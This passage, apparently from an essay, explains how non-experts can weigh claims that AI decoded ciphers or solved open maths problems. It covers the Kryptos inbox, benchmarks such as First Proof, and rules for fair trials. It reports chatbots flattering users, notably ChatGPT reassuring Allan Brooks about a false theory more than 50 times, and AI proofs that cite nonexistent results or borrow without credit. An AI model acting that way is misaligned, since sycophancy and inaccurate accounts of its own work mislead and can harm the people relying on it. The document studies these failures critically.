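The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which makes the first fraction 4. A novice who gave the claim a 10% chance should move to about 31%. If Y is equally accurate and worked independently, the two fractions multiply to 16 and the novice should move to 64%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at 31%. The novice should also stay at 31% if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong.

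SiliconANGLE and News9Live both reported that Gemini had explained the notes in the Nuremberg Chronicle. Neither site checked the reading, and both would probably have published the same story if it had been wrong, so their agreement with GDELT is almost no evidence that it is right. A commenter compared part of Urquhart's longer cipher with scans of a 1652 copy, which is some evidence for that solution because a wrong one would probably have failed the comparison.

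Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't always hold. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow. If a good linguist relies on a colleague's judgement, that is a reason to think better of the colleague. This exception doesn't help much with news sites, which tend to choose their sources for other reasons.

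According to Goldman, credentials are also a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that its holder has mastered what they regard as the basics of the field. Specialists can also appraise work less formally. Liam Price had no credentials in mathematics, but people who did examined his proof and said publicly that it contained a new idea. A novice can learn more from a specialist's opinion of a particular answer than from a general title such as "AI researcher".

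Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies paying for studies of their most promising drugs could explain some of the gap, but a novice would still be right to give their good news less weight. The same is true when an AI company announces what its own model has done, or when a rival dismisses it. It isn't true of a proof that anyone can check by computer, because nobody has to rely on the company's word.

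Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even in a field they don't understand, because some statements that only experts can judge now can be checked by anyone later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice has no idea how the calculations work. Similarly, the solution to a cipher is hard to find but can be easy to confirm. However, a track record covers only one kind of question, and a new version of a model starts with hardly any record of its own.

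### An objection to Goldman

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a question themselves when trained experts disagree about it. But it rejects his alternative, which is to judge the experts, arguing that this won't reliably give novices a better justified opinion either.

Each of the five sources on Goldman's list requires a judgement that a novice may get wrong, which is a serious worry with claims about AI. For example, the people who say they can read the Indus script include data scientists and cryptographers, and a novice may not know which of them count as experts. An outsider also can't easily tell whether two specialists reached their conclusions independently. A novice who makes a few mistakes with the list could end up more confident but no better informed.

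Goldman's point about track records partly answers the objection. Once an answer can be checked, a novice can see who was right without asking another expert. People who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others, including those they trained. Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally have such records. The reply works well for ciphers and for mathematics that a computer can verify, but badly for a question such as why somebody annotated a book five centuries ago, where the answer may never become checkable. In such cases the objection succeeds, and the novice should leave the question open instead of backing the more impressive expert.

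### Experts outside their field

Goldman's novices know that they are novices, but the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes experts who become novices without noticing, by passing judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. He calls this epistemic trespassing. One of his examples is the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling, who promoted large doses of vitamin C. When medical researchers concluded that the treatment didn't have the promised effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Trespassers can mislead a novice more easily than cranks can, because their credentials are real.

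AI engineers who announce decipherments risk overstepping their expertise. In programming, a bad idea often fails a test within minutes, so engineers who have learned to trust their judgement usually have good reason to. An undeciphered script provides no such test, and the next translation may seem to confirm a wrong one. Siva Raj ran a control on his reading of the Indus seals, as a careful data scientist would, but it tested little that specialists didn't already know.

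Subject experts step outside their field when they judge AI. A palaeographer who tried a free chatbot two years ago and found its transcriptions hopeless may still be telling colleagues that AI can't read court rolls. She was qualified to judge those transcriptions, but her conclusion about AI depends on which model and settings she used and how many pages she tested. Experts can make the same mistake in AI's favour, as Dan Cohen did when he declared handwriting recognition solved after testing three letters.

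Whether AI has deciphered a lost script is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, which needs expertise from more than one field. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a summary of his argument, gives the example of how America should move its electricity grids to renewable energy. A climatologist and an engineer can each answer a different part of that question, but either would be trespassing by answering all of it alone. Ballantyne's remedy is for experts from different fields to work together. For a decipherment, that would mean at least one person who knows the languages and one who knows how to test the method.

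People can be right about a field outside their own. Michael Ventris was an architect when he deciphered Linear B, and specialists accepted his work because it passed a test on a tablet he had never seen. Knowing how a field tests its claims may make people more willing to trust it. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, describes research in which the great majority of people who dismissed scientists' conclusions lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method.

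### A model's verdict on its own answer

The easiest way to get an opinion is to ask the model itself, "Are you sure?", but in a long conversation its reply is poor evidence. A language model computes each reply from the text so far, including any hopes the user has expressed and its own earlier replies. If fifty pages have treated an idea as a breakthrough, the next page is likely to do the same. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, has said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have wandered into absurdity and correcting course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

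Training on human approval adds to the problem because it can reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This can matter even in a short conversation. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, one hint in the prompt usually led three models to the wrong answer. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to reply as a close friend also made it endorse users' accounts of their quarrels more often. A user who has spent a week developing a theory with a chatbot has given it many hints and, in effect, put it in the role of a friend.

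Models also make mistakes when they grade their own work without any pressure from the user. Gemini, for example, described one date in the Chronicle notes as "confirmed" and then changed it. Giving a proof back to the model until it reports no more errors, as Price and Barreto do, is a good way to find mistakes, but the last report is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a proof contains an error that nobody can repair, and the model misses it in one check out of five. The chance of getting at least one clean report in ten checks is

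1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Someone who stops at the first report that finds no error will probably accept the flawed proof. If they instead decide in advance to run ten checks and count them all, they will see about eight reports of an error. Even this fails if the model misses the same error every time.

### Kryptos

*Kryptos* is a copper sculpture by Jim Sanborn that has stood at CIA headquarters since 1990. It contains four encrypted passages. Codebreakers at the US National Security Agency solved the first three in 1992, and others later solved them independently. The fourth, known as K4, has 97 letters. Sanborn has published hints that give the meaning of 24 of them, but nobody is known to have deciphered the rest.

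For years, people who thought they had solved K4 wrote to Sanborn, who eventually charged $50 to consider an answer. In August 2025, *Jim Sanborn's Secret* (Roeder, 2025) reported that about a dozen submissions were arriving every day and that language models had caused a new wave of them. Every solution was wrong, but the senders were certain they had succeeded because a chatbot had congratulated them. Sanborn said of AI, "It's telling you what you want to hear".

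His inbox shows how unreliable a chatbot's claim to have solved K4 was, but not how often chatbots falsely made that claim, because people whose chatbots admitted failure had no reason to write to him. Suppose 1,000 people had sent in chatbot solutions. If each solution had even a 0.3% chance of being right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was correct. A novice can use this track record without knowing anything about ciphers.

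Sanborn had a financial interest in rejecting solutions, because he planned to auction the answer. In September 2025, weeks before the auction, the journalists Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne emailed him the correct text. Sanborn acknowledged that they had it, which makes his rejection of the other answers easier to believe.

Scientific American's *How the World’s Most Famous Code Was Cracked* explains that Kobek and Byrne asked to see Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian Institution and found the text on scraps of paper. "They discovered it. They did not decipher it", Sanborn said in The Durango Herald. Elonka Dunin, who helps run one of the largest groups of Kryptos enthusiasts, told Scientific American that people who claim a solution but can't show the method "just get booed out of the room". Asking for the method is a sensible rule for novices too. Anyone who has it can encrypt the proposed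 text and compare the result with the letters on the sculpture, so it doesn't matter who found the text or how sure they are.

AI has not derived the text from the cipher either. Paradigm, an investment firm that specialises in cryptocurrency, won the auction. When it came forward in June 2026, its *Project Kryptos* reported an "explosion" of attempts using AI, none successful, and nobody has announced a solution since. Kobek and Byrne have kept the text to themselves.

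Paradigm has replaced Sanborn's inbox with an automatic checker. Sanborn typed the answer into a new laptop, where a program turned it into a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. An online service then used a secret key to make a verification tag from the hash. The checker accepts a submission only if it produces the same tag, however confident or flattering the sender is. Changing one letter of a text changes its whole hash, so a near miss gets no credit. Paradigm wiped the laptop and says it has never seen the answer. Each attempt costs $1, to discourage mass guessing.

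Paradigm suggests that AI attempts to solve Kryptos may have failed because solvers couldn't tell whether their tools were improving. So it has published ten practice puzzles in the same style, in order of difficulty, with a $1,000 prize for the first person to solve each.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, who had not finished high school, had no similar way to check what a chatbot told him. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how he asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025, after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and within 36 messages it was telling him that the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to have such ideas.

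Over the next few days the conversation produced a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers gain new properties as time passes. ChatGPT told him that the theory had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers. He also took ChatGPT's advice to call himself an independent researcher on LinkedIn, a title anyone can adopt, so that people would take him seriously.

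Almost none of the experts Brooks contacted answered. Experts who ignore unexpected messages do so whether the claims are true or false, so Brooks could learn very little from their silence, but ChatGPT told him it was a sign of how serious his findings were. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. In Goldman's terms, the later replies were followers of the earlier ones. ChatGPT was about as likely to give them if the theory was false as if it was true, so fifty replies gave Brooks no more evidence than one.

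According to Milton, Brooks consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, twice. Short accounts of the case usually say simply that Gemini ended his belief in the discovery. The first time, Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if chronoarithmics were viable. ChatGPT readily agreed despite the condition, and Brooks remained uncertain. On 24 May, having realised that his earlier prompts had been leading, he opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real close to 0%, and suggested that the other AI was reflecting its user's excitement. Both replies came from Gemini, so the new conversation and neutral wording probably mattered more than the switch to another company's chatbot.

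For the next half hour Brooks copied each chatbot's arguments to the other. This made him the novice in Goldman's problem, and Gemini's side won. One of its arguments, which a person without mathematics can understand, was that ChatGPT's claimed solutions did not really solve the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao also looked at the theory later, and saw a warning sign in the way it blurred the precise meanings of technical terms with their informal ones.

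ChatGPT then apologised and produced documents explaining how it had misled Brooks. Its explanation deserves no more trust than its earlier praise, because both matched what Brooks believed at the time. The episode lasted 19 days by Milton's dates, or three weeks in other accounts. Throughout it, Brooks barely ate, slept badly and feared he was under surveillance. He is now suing OpenAI.

### A second opinion from a fresh session

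People who get a striking answer from a chatbot are often told to show it to a new session or a different model, without saying that the work is theirs. This is good advice, because a new session doesn't contain the earlier enthusiasm, and a model should be less likely to flatter the author if it isn't told who that is. In spring 2025, however, ChatGPT began to draw on details from users' previous chats, so the earlier enthusiasm may carry over into a new session if that feature is on.

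The wording of the prompt matters as much as the session it is used in. "Find the mistake in this" is also a leading prompt, and can produce a convincing objection to a correct answer. The user can test for this by giving the model the same prompt with an answer already known to be right. If the model reports a mistake there too, its criticism of the other answer is little evidence of an error.

It also matters whether the user submits the work or only the story behind it. Brooks described a hypothetical discovery and asked for the odds, so Gemini's answer was based on how plausible the discovery sounded, without any mathematics to check. That was enough for him because the claim was highly implausible and false. But if someone had asked the same kind of question about Liam Price's single prompt, a model could reasonably have given very low odds of success and been wrong, so Price needed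 somebody to examine the proof.

Even when a second model receives the work, it can make the same errors as the first. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so if a popular website contains a false translation, two models may both repeat it. The second fraction in Goldman's formula is then close to 1. A different company's model is more likely to be independent than another session with the same model, but a different product name doesn't guarantee independence.

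Some faults are not visible in the work itself. A second model that was given only Gemini's explanation of the Chronicle notes could confirm that 5199 minus 3184 is 2015, but it would need the photographs to detect a misread numeral. If the user tried twenty methods and only one gave a readable message, the final version won't show the other nineteen. And if a model finds no earlier solution to a problem, one may still exist in a paper it never saw.

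### Whether stronger models are better judges

*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter from 1809 in six hours. The letter, ordered by Napoleon, had gone unread for more than two hundred years. After results like this, a non-specialist's claim to have solved an old cipher should be taken more seriously than it was when Sanborn's inbox was filling up. The models' opinions are probably worth more too. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reported nine letters of Urquhart's longer cipher as unsolved rather than inventing a reading.

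How much a better judge helps depends on how likely the solution was to be right beforehand. Suppose a 2026 model, in a fresh session, approves 90% of correct solutions and only 10% of wrong ones. If a solution had an even chance of being right, approval raises that to 90%. If it is another chatbot answer to K4, with perhaps one chance in 10,000, approval raises that to less than 0.1%, although the user sees the same encouraging message.

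Stronger models help most when they let users check an answer instead of trusting it. For example, a model that can run code can encrypt a proposed solution to K4 by the stated method and print the result beside the letters on the sculpture. The user can then compare the 97 letters by eye, or pay Paradigm a dollar to check the solution.

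## Rules that turn a trial into evidence

Nobody can get a wrong answer past Paradigm's checker by arguing for it, because Jim Sanborn entered the correct text before anyone could submit a solution. People who test a language model on old handwriting or an open problem can likewise decide what will count as success before they see an answer. This is the first of eleven rules, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

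| When | Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Write down the claim and what would count as success | Calling whatever the model produces a success |
| Before | Choose the tasks by lot from a stated collection | Picking tasks that happen to suit the model |
| Before | Fix an answer key without the model's help | Judging an answer by how plausible it looks |
| Before | Search for existing solutions | Taking a copied answer for a discovery |
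| During | Record the model's version, the date, the prompts, the tools and any web access | Crediting the wrong model, or hiding help that it received |
| During | Keep every run | Presenting the best attempt as a typical one |
| During | Include a control test | Being impressed by a result that the method would give anyway |
| After | Publish the denominator (the number of all runs) and the transcripts | Leaving readers to guess how often the model failed |
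| After | Have someone with subject expertise judge the answers without knowing their source | Missing errors that read well, or marking an answer down because a machine wrote it |
| After | Limit the claim to what you tested | Turning one kind of page into all handwriting |
| After | Correct mistakes in the place where you made the claim | Leaving the original readers misinformed |

Most of these rules take almost no money or effort, since anyone can save a chat or write down a prediction. The answer key and blind judging take more of both, because somebody has to find experts and persuade or pay them.

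Mathematicians have reached similar rules by looking at what goes wrong without them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies and users announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power or the overlap with earlier papers. He recommends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Under the declaration, mathematicians should disclose the AI tools they use, provide formal proofs where they can, and actively try to find and credit the sources behind a result. If they can't trace those sources, they should say so in the publication.

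### Forty pages from a parish register

Suppose a family historian with no training in old handwriting wants to know whether a language model can read seventeenth-century English parish registers, in which clergy recorded baptisms, marriages and burials. Her county record office has photographs of 9,000 such pages. She writes down her claim that the model can transcribe pages from this collection well enough for family history. A page will pass if every name and date is right and at most 2% of the other words are wrong.

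She also has to decide how to mark dates. Before 1752 the English year officially began on 25 March, so a burial recorded in February 1648 took place in February 1649 by modern reckoning. She decides that the model should copy the year as written and that converting it will count as an error. If she decided after seeing the output, she could excuse or penalise conversions depending on the result she hoped for.

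A program picks 40 of the 9,000 pages at random, and she keeps all of them, including the water-stained ones. Two palaeographers transcribe each page separately, then compare their versions and agree on a final text. Local societies have printed many parish registers, so she also looks for published transcriptions and finds them for 12 of the 40 pages.

She then gives each page to the model once, in a new chat, with the same prompt and web access switched off. As a control, she adds five pages that both palaeographers consider illegible. The model marks four of them as unreadable but produces a list of baptisms for the fifth. She will have to publish that result too, because it shows that the model sometimes invents entries for illegible pages.

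A third palaeographer marks the output against the agreed text. The family historian has mixed in volunteers' transcriptions in the same format, so the marker doesn't know which came from the model. Of the 40 pages, 34 (85%) pass.

To show how far chance could have affected that figure, she calculates a 95% Wilson interval, a common alternative to the exact interval for a success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

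Here p is 0.85, n is 40 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 71% to 93%. With 136 passes out of 160 pages, the rate would still be 85%, but the interval would narrow to between 79% and 90%. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as much of the palaeographers' time.

She can now write:

> In December 2026 this version of the model, working from one photograph per page without web access, met our standard on 34 of 40 random pages from the county's seventeenth-century parish registers (85%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 93%).

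She can't write "AI can now read seventeenth-century handwriting", because she tested one model on one kind of document from one county. A private letter has fewer stock phrases than a list of burials and may be much harder to read. She also can't write "The model gets 85% of the words right", because 85% is the share of pages that passed. A page with one wrong surname fails even if every other word is correct, so the share of correct words is probably much higher.

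She should report the pages with printed transcriptions separately. If the model passed 11 of those 12 pages and 23 of the other 28 (82%), copying could explain only a small part of its success. If it passed all 12 but only 22 of the others, she would have more reason to suspect that it had memorised some of the printed texts, though with so few pages the difference could still be luck.

### First Proof

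Eleven mathematicians tried to meet several of these conditions in February 2026. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they posed ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, which they kept encrypted until 13 February. People and companies had about a week to try the questions with any AI system they liked.

Keeping the answers private did not completely prevent contamination, which Scientific American reported in two of the problems. In the organisers' own trials, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

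OpenAI gave the problems to an unreleased model and shared its attempts on 14 February. The company at first claimed six likely solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the count to five, because the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded the company that its solution to problem 2 was wrong.

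OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and had asked it to expand or clarify proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, they had chosen the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The Stack reported that the challenge's rules barred human help and that OpenAI had not kept clear records of its transcripts. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. OpenAI deserves credit for correcting its count quickly and in public, but we can't tell from the five solutions how many problems the model would have solved without help.

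In the first round, nobody was responsible for grading the answers. Mathematicians discussed them on a public message board, and the Harvard Mathematics Department says some were nearly impossible to vet. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran all the tests themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They wrote down beforehand what was new about each proof, how it worked and how difficult it was. They then tried the problems on several models through a service that stored none of the data. They dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because an AI search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

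Four AI systems then attempted the ten problems in a single run, with a limit of 24 hours and no human input. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check it. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names before two or three referees read each solution. Referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

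The referees caught faults that few lay readers could have found. One solution depended on a lemma (an intermediate result) that it attributed to published work, but the referees could not find the lemma in the sources and constructed a counterexample to it. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof, and two of them did not cite it. One of those two followed the proof line by line in places and reused its labels. Both uncited adaptations were mathematically correct, so checking only for correctness would have missed the borrowing.

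The third round, in October, deducted points for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by bluffing. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra answered seven problems correctly and that ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, answered nine. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Liam Price, who had prompted the solution to Erdős problem 1196, as a member of the ProofCouncil team.

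| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Anyone who took part | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who judged | Open discussion online | 30 referees, blind | 30 referees, blind |
| OpenAI's model | 5 of 10, by its own count and with some help | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | Did not take part | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

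Ten problems are still a small sample. The Wilson interval for nine out of ten runs from 60% to 98%, and for seven out of ten from 40% to 89%. Each round also used new problems, so some of the improvement since June could come from easier questions. The organisers chose problems that balanced different fields and needed an unusual idea, rather than choosing at random. The scores therefore apply to problems that mathematicians had already solved with short proofs, and are weaker evidence of how a model would do on a randomly chosen research question. The next round is due in January 2027.

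### The Vesuvius Challenge

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that experts have already solved. The Vesuvius Challenge had no answer key, so it set a standard in advance and had experts judge the entries. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum to charcoal, and the scrolls crumble if anyone tries to unroll them. In March 2023 the computer scientist Brent Seales and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross released X-ray scans of some scrolls and offered prizes to anyone who could read them.

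The main prize, which grew to $700,000, required four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85% of the characters legible. The organisers published this standard before anyone had read a word in the unopened scrolls, so they could not have fitted it to a result.

Much of the progress came from people with no training in papyrology, the study of ancient texts on papyrus. Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur with a background in physics, spent hours looking at the scans, noticed a texture like cracked mud where there had been ink, and told the other competitors. Luke Farritor, an undergraduate in Nebraska, trained a program to find the same texture, and in October 2023 it revealed the Greek word for "purple". The following February, Farritor won the main prize with Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger. The challenge's papyrologists examined the entries independently, and each recovered more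 text from the winning entry than from any other.

The winners' programs looked for ink in small patches of the scan. They were not language models and used no knowledge of Greek, so they could not complete a familiar phrase as a chatbot might when transcribing a court roll. Intelligible Greek in the resulting images was therefore good evidence that the ink was real. People testing chatbots can't separate finding the letters from interpreting them as cleanly, so they need an answer key more.

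### Counting the failures

After Kevin Weil's mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems drew attention to Thomas Bloom's website, Terence Tao started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to the problems. His wiki cautions that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that people seldom report failed attempts. Readers can't get a success rate by dividing the wiki's successes by the number of problems on Bloom's site, because many models may have failed on some problems, while others may never have been tried. The wiki is a good source of evidence that AI has contributed to particular problems, and for comparing those contributions with earlier literature.

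Other researchers chose the full set of problems to count before they started. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an AI agent that attempted 353 open Erdős problems and resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Readers also need to know what such totals count. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were statements written in Lean, and that several could come from a single problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had settled unambiguously.

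Adamczewski and Bloom call solutions announced without the failures "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom had previously criticised using his list as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For the new test he selected the open problems that looked hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 statements. Each model got one attempt at each statement, with a $300 budget and no human guidance. An answer counted only if it passed a check in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the statements, and the other four models solved none.

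By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. That figure includes solutions from other people and companies, and from Epoch AI's own less systematic attempts, some of which had larger budgets. It shows how quickly the problems were solved when people could use any method and spend any amount, whereas the 3% is one model's result from a single attempt for $300. Epoch AI lists the two separately on its page and says that only the official runs count towards a model's score.

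OpenAI's announcements have changed in a similar way. In August 2026 its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, it did give the number of attempts. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so it got a result on roughly 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. That is an extraordinary achievement on open problems, and knowing the number of attempts makes it more informative. OpenAI also keeps a public list of corrections, which by 10 October included three withdrawn proofs and 14 repairs, but it published the prompts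 for only ten of the results.

Unlike these tests, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used randomly chosen tasks. The researchers collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, drew 200 papers at random and then drew one conjecture from each, so that a paper with dozens of conjectures would not dominate the sample. OpenAI's models made up to three passes and could build on earlier attempts in the later ones. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left the other 75 conjectures unresolved. Jenne and colleagues published all of these totals and called the 125 answers candidates because no specialist had checked them.

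A non-specialist could copy most of this design with 20 conjectures and a spreadsheet. The median cost of a pass was between $0.41 and $1.71, but checking the answers would cost far more.

### The cost of expert review

In June, First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to assess 39 solutions, which works out at about a day and a half of one referee's time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its solutions for about $12 each. By October a solution from GPT-6 Astra cost less than $4, but the organisers still needed 30 experts for two days. Adamczewski and Bloom note that someone has to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

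Few hobbyists can arrange such a meeting. Tao reports that the Erdős problems site already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves. Requiring a specialist to review every claim would leave most claims unchecked indefinitely.

Experts are more likely to agree to an hour's work than to an open-ended request for an opinion, so it helps to reduce what they have to do. Mathematicians can ask for a proof in Lean, which leaves the expert to check only the statement and its importance. When there are many similar answers, an expert can check a random sample. If a palaeographer examines 30 random pages from a thousand transcriptions and finds no serious error, the family historian can be 95% confident that fewer than about one page in ten has one, because at that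 error rate the chance of finding none in 30 pages would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The person making the claim can also do the preparation, by putting each photograph beside its transcription, marking the doubtful words and listing the printed sources already searched.

Paying referees also helps. First Proof gives its referees modest research funding, using money from foundations and AI companies. The companies' donations are unrestricted, and the organisers publish the referees' reports, so outsiders can check them for signs of favouritism.

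### Whether AI can do the reviewing

AI reviewers are cheap and can check large numbers of proofs, but they are not a substitute for experts. Jenne and colleagues asked a new instance of the same model to check each proposed solution, and 84% passed. This check may have removed many bad answers, but nobody knows how many of the approved ones are right. Jenne and colleagues say that true verification would need experts.

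The AI review also could not settle whether an answer had addressed the intended question. Some of the proposed counterexamples were very simple, such as a graph with a single point. These may refute a conjecture as written only because its authors forgot to exclude a trivial case. Jenne and colleagues asked the models about this too, and had them rate the novelty of each counterexample. Of those from the first two passes that survived the review, the models classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. An announcement that AI had refuted dozens of published conjectures could be literally true but misleading about what it had done.

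The reviewers' accuracy also has to be tested. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI proof-checkers that uses the human referees' reports from First Proof as its answer key. To keep the checkers from looking up the reports, the researchers blocked the First Proof website and audited the pages the checkers visited. They also added a step to check that each proof addressed the assigned problem. The test was possible only because human experts had already graded the proofs. New models and new fields will need new reports, but experts could write them for a sample of answers and leave the rest to a checker that had done well on that sample.

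For now, it is more realistic to use AI reviewers as filters. Suppose 1,000 people submit solutions, of which 50 are right, and an AI reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It will pass 45 right solutions and 95 wrong ones. The experts then have 140 to read instead of 1,000, but they never see five of the right ones. Tao also supports such filters, but insists that journals still need human referees.

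### How much a post owes its readers

Strict rules could do harm if people applied them to everything. Handmer's informal remark about cracked mud helped other people read a scroll, though he had no credentials. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. That is a reasonable condition for a mathematics paper, and the paper on problem 1196 met it because specialists had joined Price as co-authors. But Price did not understand the proof when he sent it to Kevin Barreto, so the paper would not exist if the same condition had applied to showing someone an interesting answer.

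The demands should therefore grow with the claim:

- **"Look at this."** The author owes readers the name and version of the model, the date, the prompt, the full output and the number of attempts. This takes a few minutes.
- **"It got this right."** The author also needs a check against something other than the model, such as an independent transcription or a program that runs.
- **"It can do this."** One correct answer is no longer enough. The author needs tasks chosen by lot, a standard set in advance, and the results of every run.
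- **"Solved", "first" or "breakthrough".** The author needs a search for earlier solutions and a named person with subject expertise who has examined the work and is willing to say so.

On this scale, the GDELT Project's post about the Nuremberg Chronicle included nearly everything needed for a claim of "look at this", but it claimed "solved". A headline such as "Gemini suggests an explanation for these notes; can anyone read the numerals?" would have needed little more evidence than the post gave, and might have reached a palaeographer who could help.

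This scheme doesn't stop other people from sharing a modest post with "solved" written above it. Authors can make this harder by stating the result's limits in the headline or image, since people copy those parts. Anyone who replaces "suggests" with "solves" is making a new claim and should provide evidence for it.
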